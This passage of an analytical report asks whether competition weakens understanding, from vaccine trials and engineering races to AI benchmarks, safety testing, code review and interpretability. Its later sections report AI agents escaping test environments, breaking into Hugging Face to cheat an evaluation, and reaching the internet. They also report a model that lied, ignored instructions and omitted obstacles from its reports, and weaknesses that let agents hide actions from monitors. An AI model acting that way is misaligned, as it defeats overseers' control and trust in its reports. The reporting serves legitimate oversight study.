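of cases. Moderna's trial had about 30,000 participants and gave a similar result. American regulators authorised both vaccines in December 2020, less than a year after Chinese scientists had published the virus's genetic sequence.

Vaccine developers in 2020 saved time mainly by overlapping steps they would normally do in order. They planned large trials while smaller ones were still running, and started manufacturing before they knew whether the vaccine worked. Suppose preparing a factory costs $1 billion and takes six months, and the vaccine has an even chance of succeeding. Starting early wastes $500 million on average but brings a successful vaccine to the public six months sooner. A company would normally hesitate, because most experimental vaccines fail. But in 2020 the potential sales were enormous, and governments took over much of the risk by paying for development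 or ordering doses in advance.

Two other advantages had nothing to do with rivalry. The virus was spreading so widely that the trials soon recorded enough cases to compare the groups. Much of the understanding that the race depended on also existed before it started. Researchers had spent years studying related coronaviruses and had learned how to hold the spike protein, the part of the virus these vaccines imitate, in a shape that produces a strong immune response.

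Developers may well have wanted to keep the trials, since few people would take a vaccine they distrusted. In September 2020, nine companies publicly promised not to seek approval without evidence from large trials. But they had little choice in the United States, where the regulator expected such evidence before authorising a vaccine.

Russia's rules allowed its government to register a vaccine before the large trial had begun. In August 2020 it registered a COVID-19 vaccine called Sputnik V after trials on 76 people, and presented it as the world's first. So the temptation to skip the large trial was real. The developers later published results from a large trial, reporting an efficacy of about 92%. Outside scientists questioned some of the data, but the vaccine seems to have worked.

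A trial can show that a vaccine works without explaining why. The University of Oxford and AstraZeneca accidentally gave some volunteers a half dose followed by a full one, and reported 90% efficacy in this group, compared with 62% in those given two full doses. They could not explain the difference at first. Later analysis suggested that the longer gap between doses was probably responsible, rather than the smaller first dose. A slower project might have found the reason before releasing the vaccine, but people would have gone unprotected in the meantime.

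The trials also could not reliably detect very rare harms. If a side effect occurs in one person in 50,000 and 20,000 people receive the vaccine, the expected number of cases is 0.4, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−0.4), or 67%. Regulators identified a rare clotting disorder linked to the AstraZeneca vaccine only in spring 2021, after millions of people had received it. A slower trial of the same size would very likely have missed it too.

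### What a handful of cases can establish

These cases show how a deadline or a rival affects particular decisions. Whitehouse asked for time to test, Field refused, and Brett later explained why the company had been in a hurry. Large data sets rarely contain such detail. Cases can also rule out simple explanations. Comparing the N1 with the Saturn V, for example, shows that racing to the Moon did not inevitably mean skipping ground tests.

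Historical engineering races can't show how often racing causes harm, because people mostly study the projects that went badly. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 large engineering projects have a serious rival, and that 2% of projects end in disaster whether or not they have one. A historian who studies only the 20 disasters will find that 16 of them, or 80%, had rivals, even though rivals make no difference in this example. Studying the successes too would correct the impression that rivalry causes disasters, since 80% of the successes also had rivals.

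Investigators also look harder for signs of haste after a failure. To save time, NASA flew the first Saturn V in 1967 with all its stages live, instead of testing them in flight one by one. The second Saturn V shook violently and lost two engines on the way up. NASA put a crew on the third and sent them around the Moon. If the crew had died, investigators would surely have judged these decisions reckless, and historians would now cite them, along with Korolev's missing test stand, as examples of haste.

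The bias can also run the other way. A team may rush, fail to understand what it has built, and never find out because nothing goes wrong. Such a project adds to the understanding gap, but there is no failure for anyone to investigate.

To estimate a rate, a historian would need a list of projects chosen without regard to their outcomes. The cable inquiry came closest, since it counted the miles of cable that worked as well as those that had failed. But its figures don't separate the cables that companies rushed from those they didn't.

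## Whether haste has weakened published AI research

Published AI research is easier to sample than historical engineering projects because researchers publish tens of thousands of papers a year, many with code, and anyone can pick some and check them. Several teams have recently done this and found plenty of faults, but establishing that haste caused them is harder.

### The alchemy dispute

The complaint is older than the present race between AI companies. In December 2017, Google researcher Ali Rahimi said in an award speech at NIPS (now NeurIPS), a leading machine-learning conference, that machine learning had "become alchemy", as the technology news site Synced (2017) reported. Rahimi and his co-author Benjamin Recht explained in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that by "alchemy" they meant a method that produces practical results, and that they had not intended an insult. They worried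 about a growing gap between the field's successes and its understanding of its techniques. They did not blame racing, and said the gap had no single root cause.

Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, was insulted by Rahimi's talk. He replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that engineering artefacts have almost always come before the theory that explains them. Vincenti's examples of steam engines and propellers support LeCun's historical claim. But researchers can run informative experiments long before they have a theory, and Recht wanted more of these, according to an article that Bownds (2018) reposted. In the same article, Csaba Szepesvári of DeepMind complained that a paper had a better chance of publication if its algorithm beat a benchmark, a standard test for comparing systems, than if the paper helped explain how the software worked.

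In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt described four bad habits, including failing to identify where an improvement came from. Suppose a team adds a new component to a model, trains it for twice as long, and spends a month adjusting its hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training. The score rises from 70 to 76, and the team credits the component. An ablation, which tests the model without the component, might still give 75. The older model might also have reached 75 with a month of adjustment. Unless the team checks for these possibilities, it can report a reliable score and still be wrong about what caused the improvement.

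Haste has weakened some published AI research. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) cites work from three areas of machine learning where simple, well-tuned older methods outperformed newer ones after months of supposed progress.

### How luck can look like progress

Hochlehnert and colleagues asked whether the same thing was happening with reasoning models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and many teams published ways to improve small models derived from it. Most used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. By April, Hochlehnert's group had retested many of these results under one standard procedure.

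The developers of three models called Open-RS had reported gains of 10–15% on several mathematics benchmarks. In the retest, these models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME'24, a competition exam with 30 questions, compared with 28.7% for the DeepSeek model they started from. Among the reinforcement-learning variants of that model, only DeepScaleR improved robustly across benchmarks.

Such mistakes are easy to make with small exams. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model's score changes with the random seed, the number that determines those choices. One question on AIME'24 is worth 3.3 points, and the DeepSeek model's score had a standard deviation of 4.8 points across runs.

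Suppose a team invents a method that has no effect. The table shows how often it would still appear to add at least two correct answers, or 6.7 points. The figures assume that scores vary as much as the DeepSeek model's did and roughly follow a bell curve.

| Comparison | Chance of an apparent gain of 6.7 points or more |
|---|---|
| One run of each model | 23% |
| Best of five runs of the new model, one run of the old | 54% |
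| Average of ten runs of each model | 0.1% |

A researcher can get a result like the middle row's without cheating, by trying five small variations of an idea and writing up the one that worked.

Evaluation settings can produce a false gain too. When Hochlehnert and colleagues changed only the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, some scores moved by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different computer clusters moved scores by up to 8 points. A team that chooses good settings for its own model, but copies a rival's score from a paper that used other settings, may mistake the effect of the settings for a better model.

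Some claims held up better, including those for models that other teams had trained on worked solutions from larger models. These consistently outperformed the models they were built from. OpenThinker, for example, averaged 30.5% on AIME'24, compared with 12.3% for the model it was built from, and kept a similar lead on AIME'25. Both groups of methods came from the same crowded field in roughly the same months, so competition alone can't explain why one group held up better. The difference may be partly because a gain of 18 points is hard to mistake for noise.

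### Competing for the top of a leaderboard

The best evidence that competition itself distorts results comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes set each model's score and public ranking. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on about 2 million of these contests and 243 models. They found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model and then published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

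A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on the 20th, and another Google model took the lead on the 21st. Singh and colleagues think such rapid changes would be unlikely unless companies were testing several versions at once.

Choosing the best of several scores favours lucky ones. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, from LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objects that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but reporting only the highest score turns this noise into an advantage. Each score was uncertain by about 20 points either way, so the highest score among 27 identical copies would on average be about 22 points too high.

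LMArena's better argument is that the advantage fades because users keep voting after a model's release. It estimates that a company would gain about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and less as more votes arrive. It also rejects the much larger advantage that Singh and colleagues obtained in a simulation, because that result depends on how much they assumed the versions would vary. Singh and colleagues' figures are also inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. When versions do differ in quality, testing helps a company release the better one.

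The programmer and blogger Simon Willison noted that LMArena's initial reply did not address the central complaint, that companies could leave their poor scores unpublished. Other developers could have learned from those failures. LMArena promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until enough new votes came in.

A company can also train a model to do well on the Arena. Singh and colleagues found that raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena points out that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and only 500 questions, so the figure does not carry over directly to the Arena. But the experiment shows that a model could rise in the rankings by getting better at the test and little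 else.

### What the benchmarks measure

A benchmark score can be repeatable and still not measure what researchers claim it does. This is a problem of construct validity. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured the intended ability. Of the benchmarks that defined this ability, nearly half used a contested definition.

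Bean and colleagues give the example of reusing an exam that students sit without calculators to test a model. The examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict how the model handles larger numbers. A developer who relies on the score therefore lacks scientific understanding of the model's arithmetic.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, shows that such faults can survive careful work. Each problem asks a model to fix a real bug in open-source software, and automatic tests check the fix. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems. Developers then used it widely to advertise new models.

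OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) re-examined 138 problems that one of the company's models had often failed, with at least six engineers reviewing each, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One test required a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned. The flawed problems, about 82 in all, make up 16% of the full set. If they are effectively unsolvable, a model could legitimately score at most about 84%, and the best score had already reached 80.9%.

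OpenAI also found that its GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview could recall details of some problems or solutions, which they must have seen in training. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its chain of thought contained a detail from the software's release notes that helped it guess what the hidden tests required.

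OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then audited it as well and withdrew the recommendation. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an AI-assisted review judged 200 tasks broken and human engineers judged 249 broken. Even the lower count leaves only 531 sound tasks, and a score of 80.3% means passing about 587, so the leading model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests that accepted incomplete fixes.

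Haste probably doesn't explain all of this. Writing a fair automatic test for a programming problem is difficult, and having three experts review each problem was reasonably careful. Competition probably had more effect on how people used the scores, since every company wanted a number to compare with its rivals'.

### Is competition the cause?

Hill and Stein could compare crowded protein projects with quiet ones, but no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to make the same comparison for AI topics. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, come closest. They report that the yearly number of papers in information and computer science rose by 72% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 12% in the physical sciences. They also plot the publication speed of whole fields against their standards of reproducibility. They call the plot "indicative", which is fair because fields differ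 in far more than speed. They also cite a large replication project in which only 36% of 100 psychology studies held up, so a field can have unreliable results without an industrial race.

A more direct test is whether papers written for deadlines contain more mistakes. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (*To Err Is Human*, 2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective errors, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, in 2,500 published papers. The papers came from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and from TMLR, a journal that accepts submissions all year. They checked a sample of the reported mistakes by hand and confirmed 83% of them, and found that the program missed about 40% of the errors they planted.

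| Venue | Mistakes per paper in the earliest period | Mistakes per paper in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 3.8 (2021) | 5.9 |
| ICLR | 4.1 (2018) | 5.2 |
| TMLR | 5.0 (2022–2023) | 5.5 |

Bianchi and colleagues' data give little support to their suggestion that competitive deadlines contribute to mistakes in papers. If deadlines were the main cause, the journal should have clearly fewer mistakes than the conferences, but in 2025 it fell between them. The journal may be at a disadvantage because longer papers offer more opportunities for error. Length does not explain the whole trend over time, though, since mistakes also increased within the first ten pages of NeurIPS papers.

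A smaller audit points the other way. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) covers 101 papers on predicting where programs contain faults. It found that journal papers were more reproducible than conference papers and had fewer problems. The audit does not establish whether this was because journals allow more pages or because referees ask for more rounds of revision. The lack of deadlines might be another reason. The audit also found that heavily cited papers were no better or worse than others. This is evidence against the idea that the most important work is the most rushed, but it is weak because citations come after publication and may not reflect how promising a question looked beforehand.

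Growth in the field and weak peer review are serious alternatives to haste as explanations for weaker papers. ICLR received 1,013 submissions for 2018 and 19,619 for 2026, and the number of experienced reviewers cannot have grown nineteenfold. More mistakes would get through even if authors worked no faster than before. But growth is partly a result of competition, because promising topics attract people who want to be first. A study that adjusted for growth would therefore remove some of the effect of racing along with the confounding.

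Computing cost only partly explains why researchers don't repeat their tests more often. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran their tests on a single graphics processor per machine, so most teams working on small models could have afforded ten runs of a 30-question exam. Cost is a better excuse for not training a model ten times, which is much more expensive. *RECLAIM* (2026) had four AI agents try to reproduce the claims of 100 machine-learning papers. The agents did worse on papers that needed more computing, but not because they ran out of it. On the most demanding papers, they succeeded once in 48 attempts and used only 6.2% of their computing allowance. The researchers suspect that expensive experiments are also more complicated. Because the agents were repeating finished work, their results can't show how much cost constrained the original researchers.

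The audits therefore show that much published AI research is unreliable, and that mistakes became more common in the venues Bianchi and colleagues sampled. They do not show how much of this racing caused. The case for blaming racing is more convincing for the Arena, where companies wanted first place and the rules let them hide poor results, than for research papers in general.

### Rivals as inspectors

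Competition also prompted several of these audits. Singh and many of her colleagues worked for Cohere, which sells language models and had several on the Arena. They began investigating because one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer contests than its competitors. Singh's team had a motive to find fault and LMArena had a motive to deny it, but between them they published the evidence. By September 2025, LMArena was recording every change to its ranking method in a public log.

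OpenAI likewise had a commercial interest in the benchmarks it retired, and in showing that rivals' models had been trained on the answers. Its finding still deserves some trust, because OpenAI reported the same problem in its own model and published examples of what each model reproduced.

Researchers can correct errors quickly when models and tests are shared. Hochlehnert and colleagues could retest the DeepSeek variants within about three months of R1's release because anyone could download them. Nobody outside Meta could retest its unreleased model versions, whose scores stayed private. Frontier laboratories now also withhold much of their research.

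Lipton and Steinhardt agreed in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* that the field corrects itself, but added that it does so through repeated argument about standards. That argument takes time, and rivals mostly spend theirs on claims that affect their own position. They have good reason to check whether a competitor's score is real and much less reason to find out what produced it. Some auditors go further. Hochlehnert and colleagues confirmed that a model's longer answers are more often wrong, and found no consistent sign of another reported effect, that training makes answers less varied. But a retest that confirms DeepScaleR's improvement doesn't explain why its training worked when similar methods failed.

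## What frontier laboratories do under competitive pressure

Outsiders can retest published benchmark results, but they see little of how frontier laboratories work. They rely on the companies' own documents, employees who talk to journalists anonymously, and a few studies of how programmers use AI. Every frontier laboratory has rivals, so the best available comparison is with a laboratory's own past. But its models, staff and methods have changed along with its competition, which makes the effect of competition hard to isolate.

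### Time for testing before release

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for testing the safety of new models. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) said the time had fallen from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* noted that testers had six months for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the Financial Times cited eight people familiar with the matter and reported that testing had also become less thorough. Eight sources give the report some weight, but the other outlets were all relaying this one report.

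When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. The policy describes what OpenAI intends to do, so it can't establish how many days the testers had.

The press linked the cut to OpenAI's race with Google, Meta and xAI. That is plausible, but there could be other reasons. GPT-4 was a large step, and a model that differs only slightly from its predecessor may need less new testing. Computers can also do some of the testing faster than people.

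Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 5,000, and a team of testers can work through 500 conversations a day. In five days they have a 39% chance of seeing the behaviour. In six months they would almost certainly see it, probably about a dozen times. However, an automated system could run the same number of conversations overnight, so a shorter testing period does not necessarily mean fewer tests.

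Automated tests mostly find problems somebody has thought to look for. Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, released in September. If a model's good behaviour depends on recognising a test, running more tests of the same kind won't help predict what it will do outside tests.

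OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. To test the finished GPT-6.2 Astra for six months, OpenAI would have had to start before it released GPT-6 Astra.

Outside researchers have recently criticised the conditions of testing more than its length. Alan Chan of GovAI, a think tank, told reporters in September 2026 that laboratories' published evaluations may not represent how they use their models. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports his complaint that laboratories run models internally before much safety testing and with safeguards off. OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that safeguards were off when their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. A developer can have a good reason to switch safeguards off, such as to measure everything a model can do. But the results then describe a different set-up from the one the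 public uses, and the test needs better containment.

In October 2026, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research said a pilot review earlier that year had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One weakness could have let agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

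OpenAI now describes a slower process than the one the Financial Times reported. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage of use and that the company has introduced safety cases. It acknowledges that these requirements delay releases. This is the company's own account, and it presents the changes as a response to a serious incident in July 2026, more than a year after the newspaper's report.

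### What companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies on whether they disclose 100 kinds of information, such as the computing power used in training and the code needed to repeat the company's tests. Each disclosure earns one point. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in the December 2025 edition (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

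Two researchers separately scored each company on every indicator and agreed 89% of the time. They then let the companies respond, which raised scores by about 10 points on average. The scoring within each edition therefore seems careful, but the two latest editions are hard to compare.

| | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 58 | 41 |
| Companies scored | 14 | 13 |
| Companies that submitted their own report | 14 | 7 |
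| Indicators kept unchanged from 2024 | | 9 of 100 |

Many of the new indicators are harder to satisfy. In 2024, a company could earn a point by clearly describing several things its model could do. In 2025, it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

Fewer companies took part in 2025, so the researchers had to gather public information about the other six themselves. This probably lowered the average score, because companies that write their own reports tend to score higher and can disclose new information in them. But refusing to take part is also a way of disclosing less, so some of the drop reflects a real decrease in disclosure.

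The mix of companies also changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists four companies scored for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney, which received 14 points each. Without those two, the 2025 average would have been about 45.5, so they account for roughly 5 points of the average's 17-point drop.

Some of the decline is still hard to attribute to the method. Meta, OpenAI, Amazon and Google all submitted reports in 2025 and faced the same harder indicators, but Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI lost 14, while Amazon lost only 2 and Google 6. Some companies also clearly stopped disclosing information they had previously published. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024, but not in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also reports that transparency declined in 2025, but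 it probably relies on the same index, so it should not count as separate evidence.

Competition may explain part of the secrecy. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies keep quiet about computing power because they consider it a competitive advantage. They also suggest that copyright lawsuits, which are unrelated to racing, discourage disclosure about training data. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, mainly sell to other businesses and are not leading contenders to build the most capable model. This fits the idea that racing makes companies secretive, but these companies may also score higher because business customers demand more documentation. Midjourney, whose models generate images, isn't a leading contender either, but it tied for last place.

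The information companies do publish often helps them sell. Twelve of the 13 companies published results on what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published those results at the same time. Only two released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the capability tests. None disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, which outsiders would need to know to detect the problem OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified.

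In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had also restricted its research papers, placing a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and making it harder for researchers to get approval to publish. If the report is right, this is a fairly direct effect of competition, as Arora and colleagues' study of corporate research would predict. But DeepMind's own researchers still have their findings, so an embargo needn't widen the understanding gap.

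Some laboratories have published system cards late or not at all. In spring 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available about three weeks before it published the model's card, and defended the delay by calling the release experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card, saying it was not a frontier model. Outsiders therefore had less to check when people started using these models. The companies may have run the tests on time and written them up later, so a late or missing card is only weak evidence that they skipped tests.

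### Code that engineers did not write

A laboratory could also lose understanding of its own software if its engineers no longer write or read most of it. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This self-reported figure does not measure how much of the code engineers read.

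The most detailed study of this change, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a mid-sized business software firm rather than a frontier laboratory. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output per engineer, measured in pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that a colleague normally reviews before the team merges it.

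The firm reached its goal in the tenth month. The average active developer's monthly pull requests more than doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3. The researchers estimate that AI tools raised output by about 46%, after allowing for other changes that affected everyone at the firm.

Review did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The table shows the resulting counts for every 100 pull requests the firm handled before the goal.

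| | Before the goal | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

Human reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, but on a much smaller share of the total. Automated review covered much of the rest, rising from 19% of pull requests to 84%.

The firm's merge rate stayed roughly flat, and so did its revert rate, the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change. These rates are reassuring about sudden breakdowns, but they don't measure understanding. Developers usually revert a change because they notice it causing problems. They have no reason to revert code that works for reasons nobody knows, just as aircraft makers had no reason to remove a cowling that worked.

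Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes a year, can explain 900 of them and has to revert 20. After adopting AI, it merges 2,000 a year, can explain 1,000 and reverts 40. The revert rate is 2% in both years, but the number of changes nobody can explain has risen from 100 to 1,000. Poor understanding could even lower the revert rate, because people may hesitate to remove code when they don't know what depends on it. The problems would appear later, when the software ran under unusual conditions or somebody needed to redesign it.

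He and colleagues acknowledge that these rates miss many defects and do not measure how easy the code will be to maintain. But they cite a controlled experiment in which developers who had to build on AI-assisted code were at no measurable disadvantage. They also found no sign that reviewers neglected AI-written changes in particular. Among similar changes by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones were about as likely as the others to get a human review and drew about 9% more comments.

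The study gives limited support to the idea that competitive pressure caused the thinner review. Output barely changed when the firm announced its goal, and rose as each developer started using AI and gained experience with it. A firm without rivals would also have more code to review if its developers adopted the same tools. Competition may still have encouraged the firm to set the goal, and to let pull requests through rather than hold them for a reviewer.

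Organisations that build AI show a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 code repositories from 224 such organisations. By the end of the period, 17% of pull requests contained traces of AI use. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such traces, and the rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the analysis by contributor removed this difference, which suggests that it came from a few very productive people.

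The review rate was lowest, at under 30%, for a group the paper calls fleet operators, apparently people who run many AI agents at once. But this group's rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, and it fell to 40% in repositories that stayed active throughout. So AI probably made review less common in projects where it was already light.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether people understood the code, which neither of the other studies did. In this randomised trial, several dozen software developers had to learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. The developers with the assistant did not finish significantly faster. On a quiz afterwards, taken without the assistant, they scored about 50%, compared with 67% for the other group.

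Developers who asked the assistant for explanations did better on the quiz than those who let it write the code. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which compares studies of this kind, notes that the trial observed how developers used AI but did not assign them a way to use it. The more curious developers might have learned more anyway.

This trial is better evidence about understanding than any revert rate, but it covers one short task, and its participants were not racing against competitors. It suggests how competition could widen the understanding gap at a laboratory. Engineers who accept code without asking how it works because of a deadline will probably learn less about their own systems, whereas with more time they could use the same assistant to learn more.

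### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped training its models while its rivals carried on, so competition does not override everything else.

In July, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to cheat on an internal evaluation. The breach prompted OpenAI to pause parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that one pause, in training models for release, lasted two weeks. The company also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

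Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. At the end of August it announced, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time it stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, and resumed on 1 October with internet access cut off. Later in September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

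| Decision | What came before it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses part of its training (August) | Its agents break into Hugging Face |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training and some evaluations (August) | Its models break into three organisations |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models (September) | A research model reaches the internet |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | The model performs badly in internal tests |

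The three pauses followed incidents, so they are poor evidence of foresight. A company that cared only about winning might also have paused, because another breach could drive away customers or bring in regulators.

Pausing may also have added fairly little risk of losing to a rival. In the earlier illustration, where a rival finishes at a constant hazard of 1 a year, an 11-day delay adds about a 3% chance of losing. If rivals release a better model every two months on average, that chance rises to about 17%, which is more serious but still much lower than the risk from a six-month delay.

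During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software OpenAI used and mistakes in how it had set up its own services. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that these weaknesses let agents escape their restricted environments and reach the internet.

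OpenAI therefore learned something important in 11 days that it had not discovered before the incident. That fits the suspicion that a company in a race puts off useful study until something goes wrong. But the agents that found the flaws were very capable, and earlier agents might have missed them. The exercise also taught OpenAI about its containment, not about why a model tries to get out.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of foresight, because OpenAI acted on test results before the public had the model. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said more mildly that the model wasn't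 as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done.

This decision had a commercial cost, since the model was supposed to be much better at working without human help. It came after two months of bad publicity about OpenAI's agents, and after the company had tightened its standards in response to the Hugging Face breach. Without that breach, OpenAI might have released the model. A model that ignores instructions is also a worse product, so safety and commercial interest partly favored the same decision.

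Both companies' leaders have called for the whole industry to slow down, and according to Axios, they believe they can't safely slow the race on their own. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted in the same article, points out that OpenAI has worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. Its lobbying makes the appeals less convincing, although a company could sincerely want a general slowdown and still dislike a particular bill.

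OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than two months after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra and a few days before Anthropic was due to list its shares. The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether models behave as intended, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of a similar fault. OpenAI knew about the weakness in the new model when it released it, though the model may still be much better than the shelved one in this respect, and the timing may be a coincidence.

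## Whether competition makes AI models harder to interpret

If a model leaves a known obstacle out of its report, its developer has to find it another way, such as by examining the model's chain of thought or internal computation. Competition could make both harder to read. Companies might improve their models faster than researchers can explain them. They might also choose designs that are cheaper or more capable but harder to interpret.

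### How far the research has got

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that researchers began with image-recognition networks, where they found single neurons (the network's basic units) that responded to recognisable things such as wheels or cars. When Anthropic began studying language models in 2021, it found that most neurons responded to a jumble of unrelated words. The likely cause is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many of them.

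Sparse autoencoders, a technique from signal processing, can separate some of this mixture into features, which are combinations of neurons that each correspond to one concept. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more, so the researchers had probably found 3% at most. They had also begun to trace how features activate one another. When somebody asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which helps activate one for Austin.

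Amodei hopes for a test like a brain scan that would reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced models. He would bet strongly on having one within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. But he also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. On those dates, people would use such systems for roughly three to nine years before they could examine them properly. Anthropic's own, more ambitious goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. But a method can detect a problem without explaining it, so Anthropic could reach this goal and still lack scientific understanding of its models.

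Amodei describes a race between two lines of research, interpretability and model intelligence. Rivalry between companies and countries affects how fast model intelligence advances. He argues that if the United States were a year or two ahead of China, it could use part of that lead to work on interpretability, but if both countries reached powerful AI together, any slowdown would be essentially impossible. By his own timeline, even a two-year lead would probably be too short unless interpretability matured early. Anthropic would benefit from the export controls he recommends to secure that lead, because they would hold back some of its competitors.

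Horvitz and West warned in *Science* in June 2026 that the opportunity to understand AI is shrinking. This could happen even without competition, if a lone developer's models improved faster than its explanations of them.

### Google DeepMind changes its aim

By late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, one of the leading teams in the field, had stopped trying to explain whole models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team announced that it would instead work on specific safety problems and judge its methods by whether they helped. One suitable task is to uncover a goal that other researchers have deliberately trained into a model.

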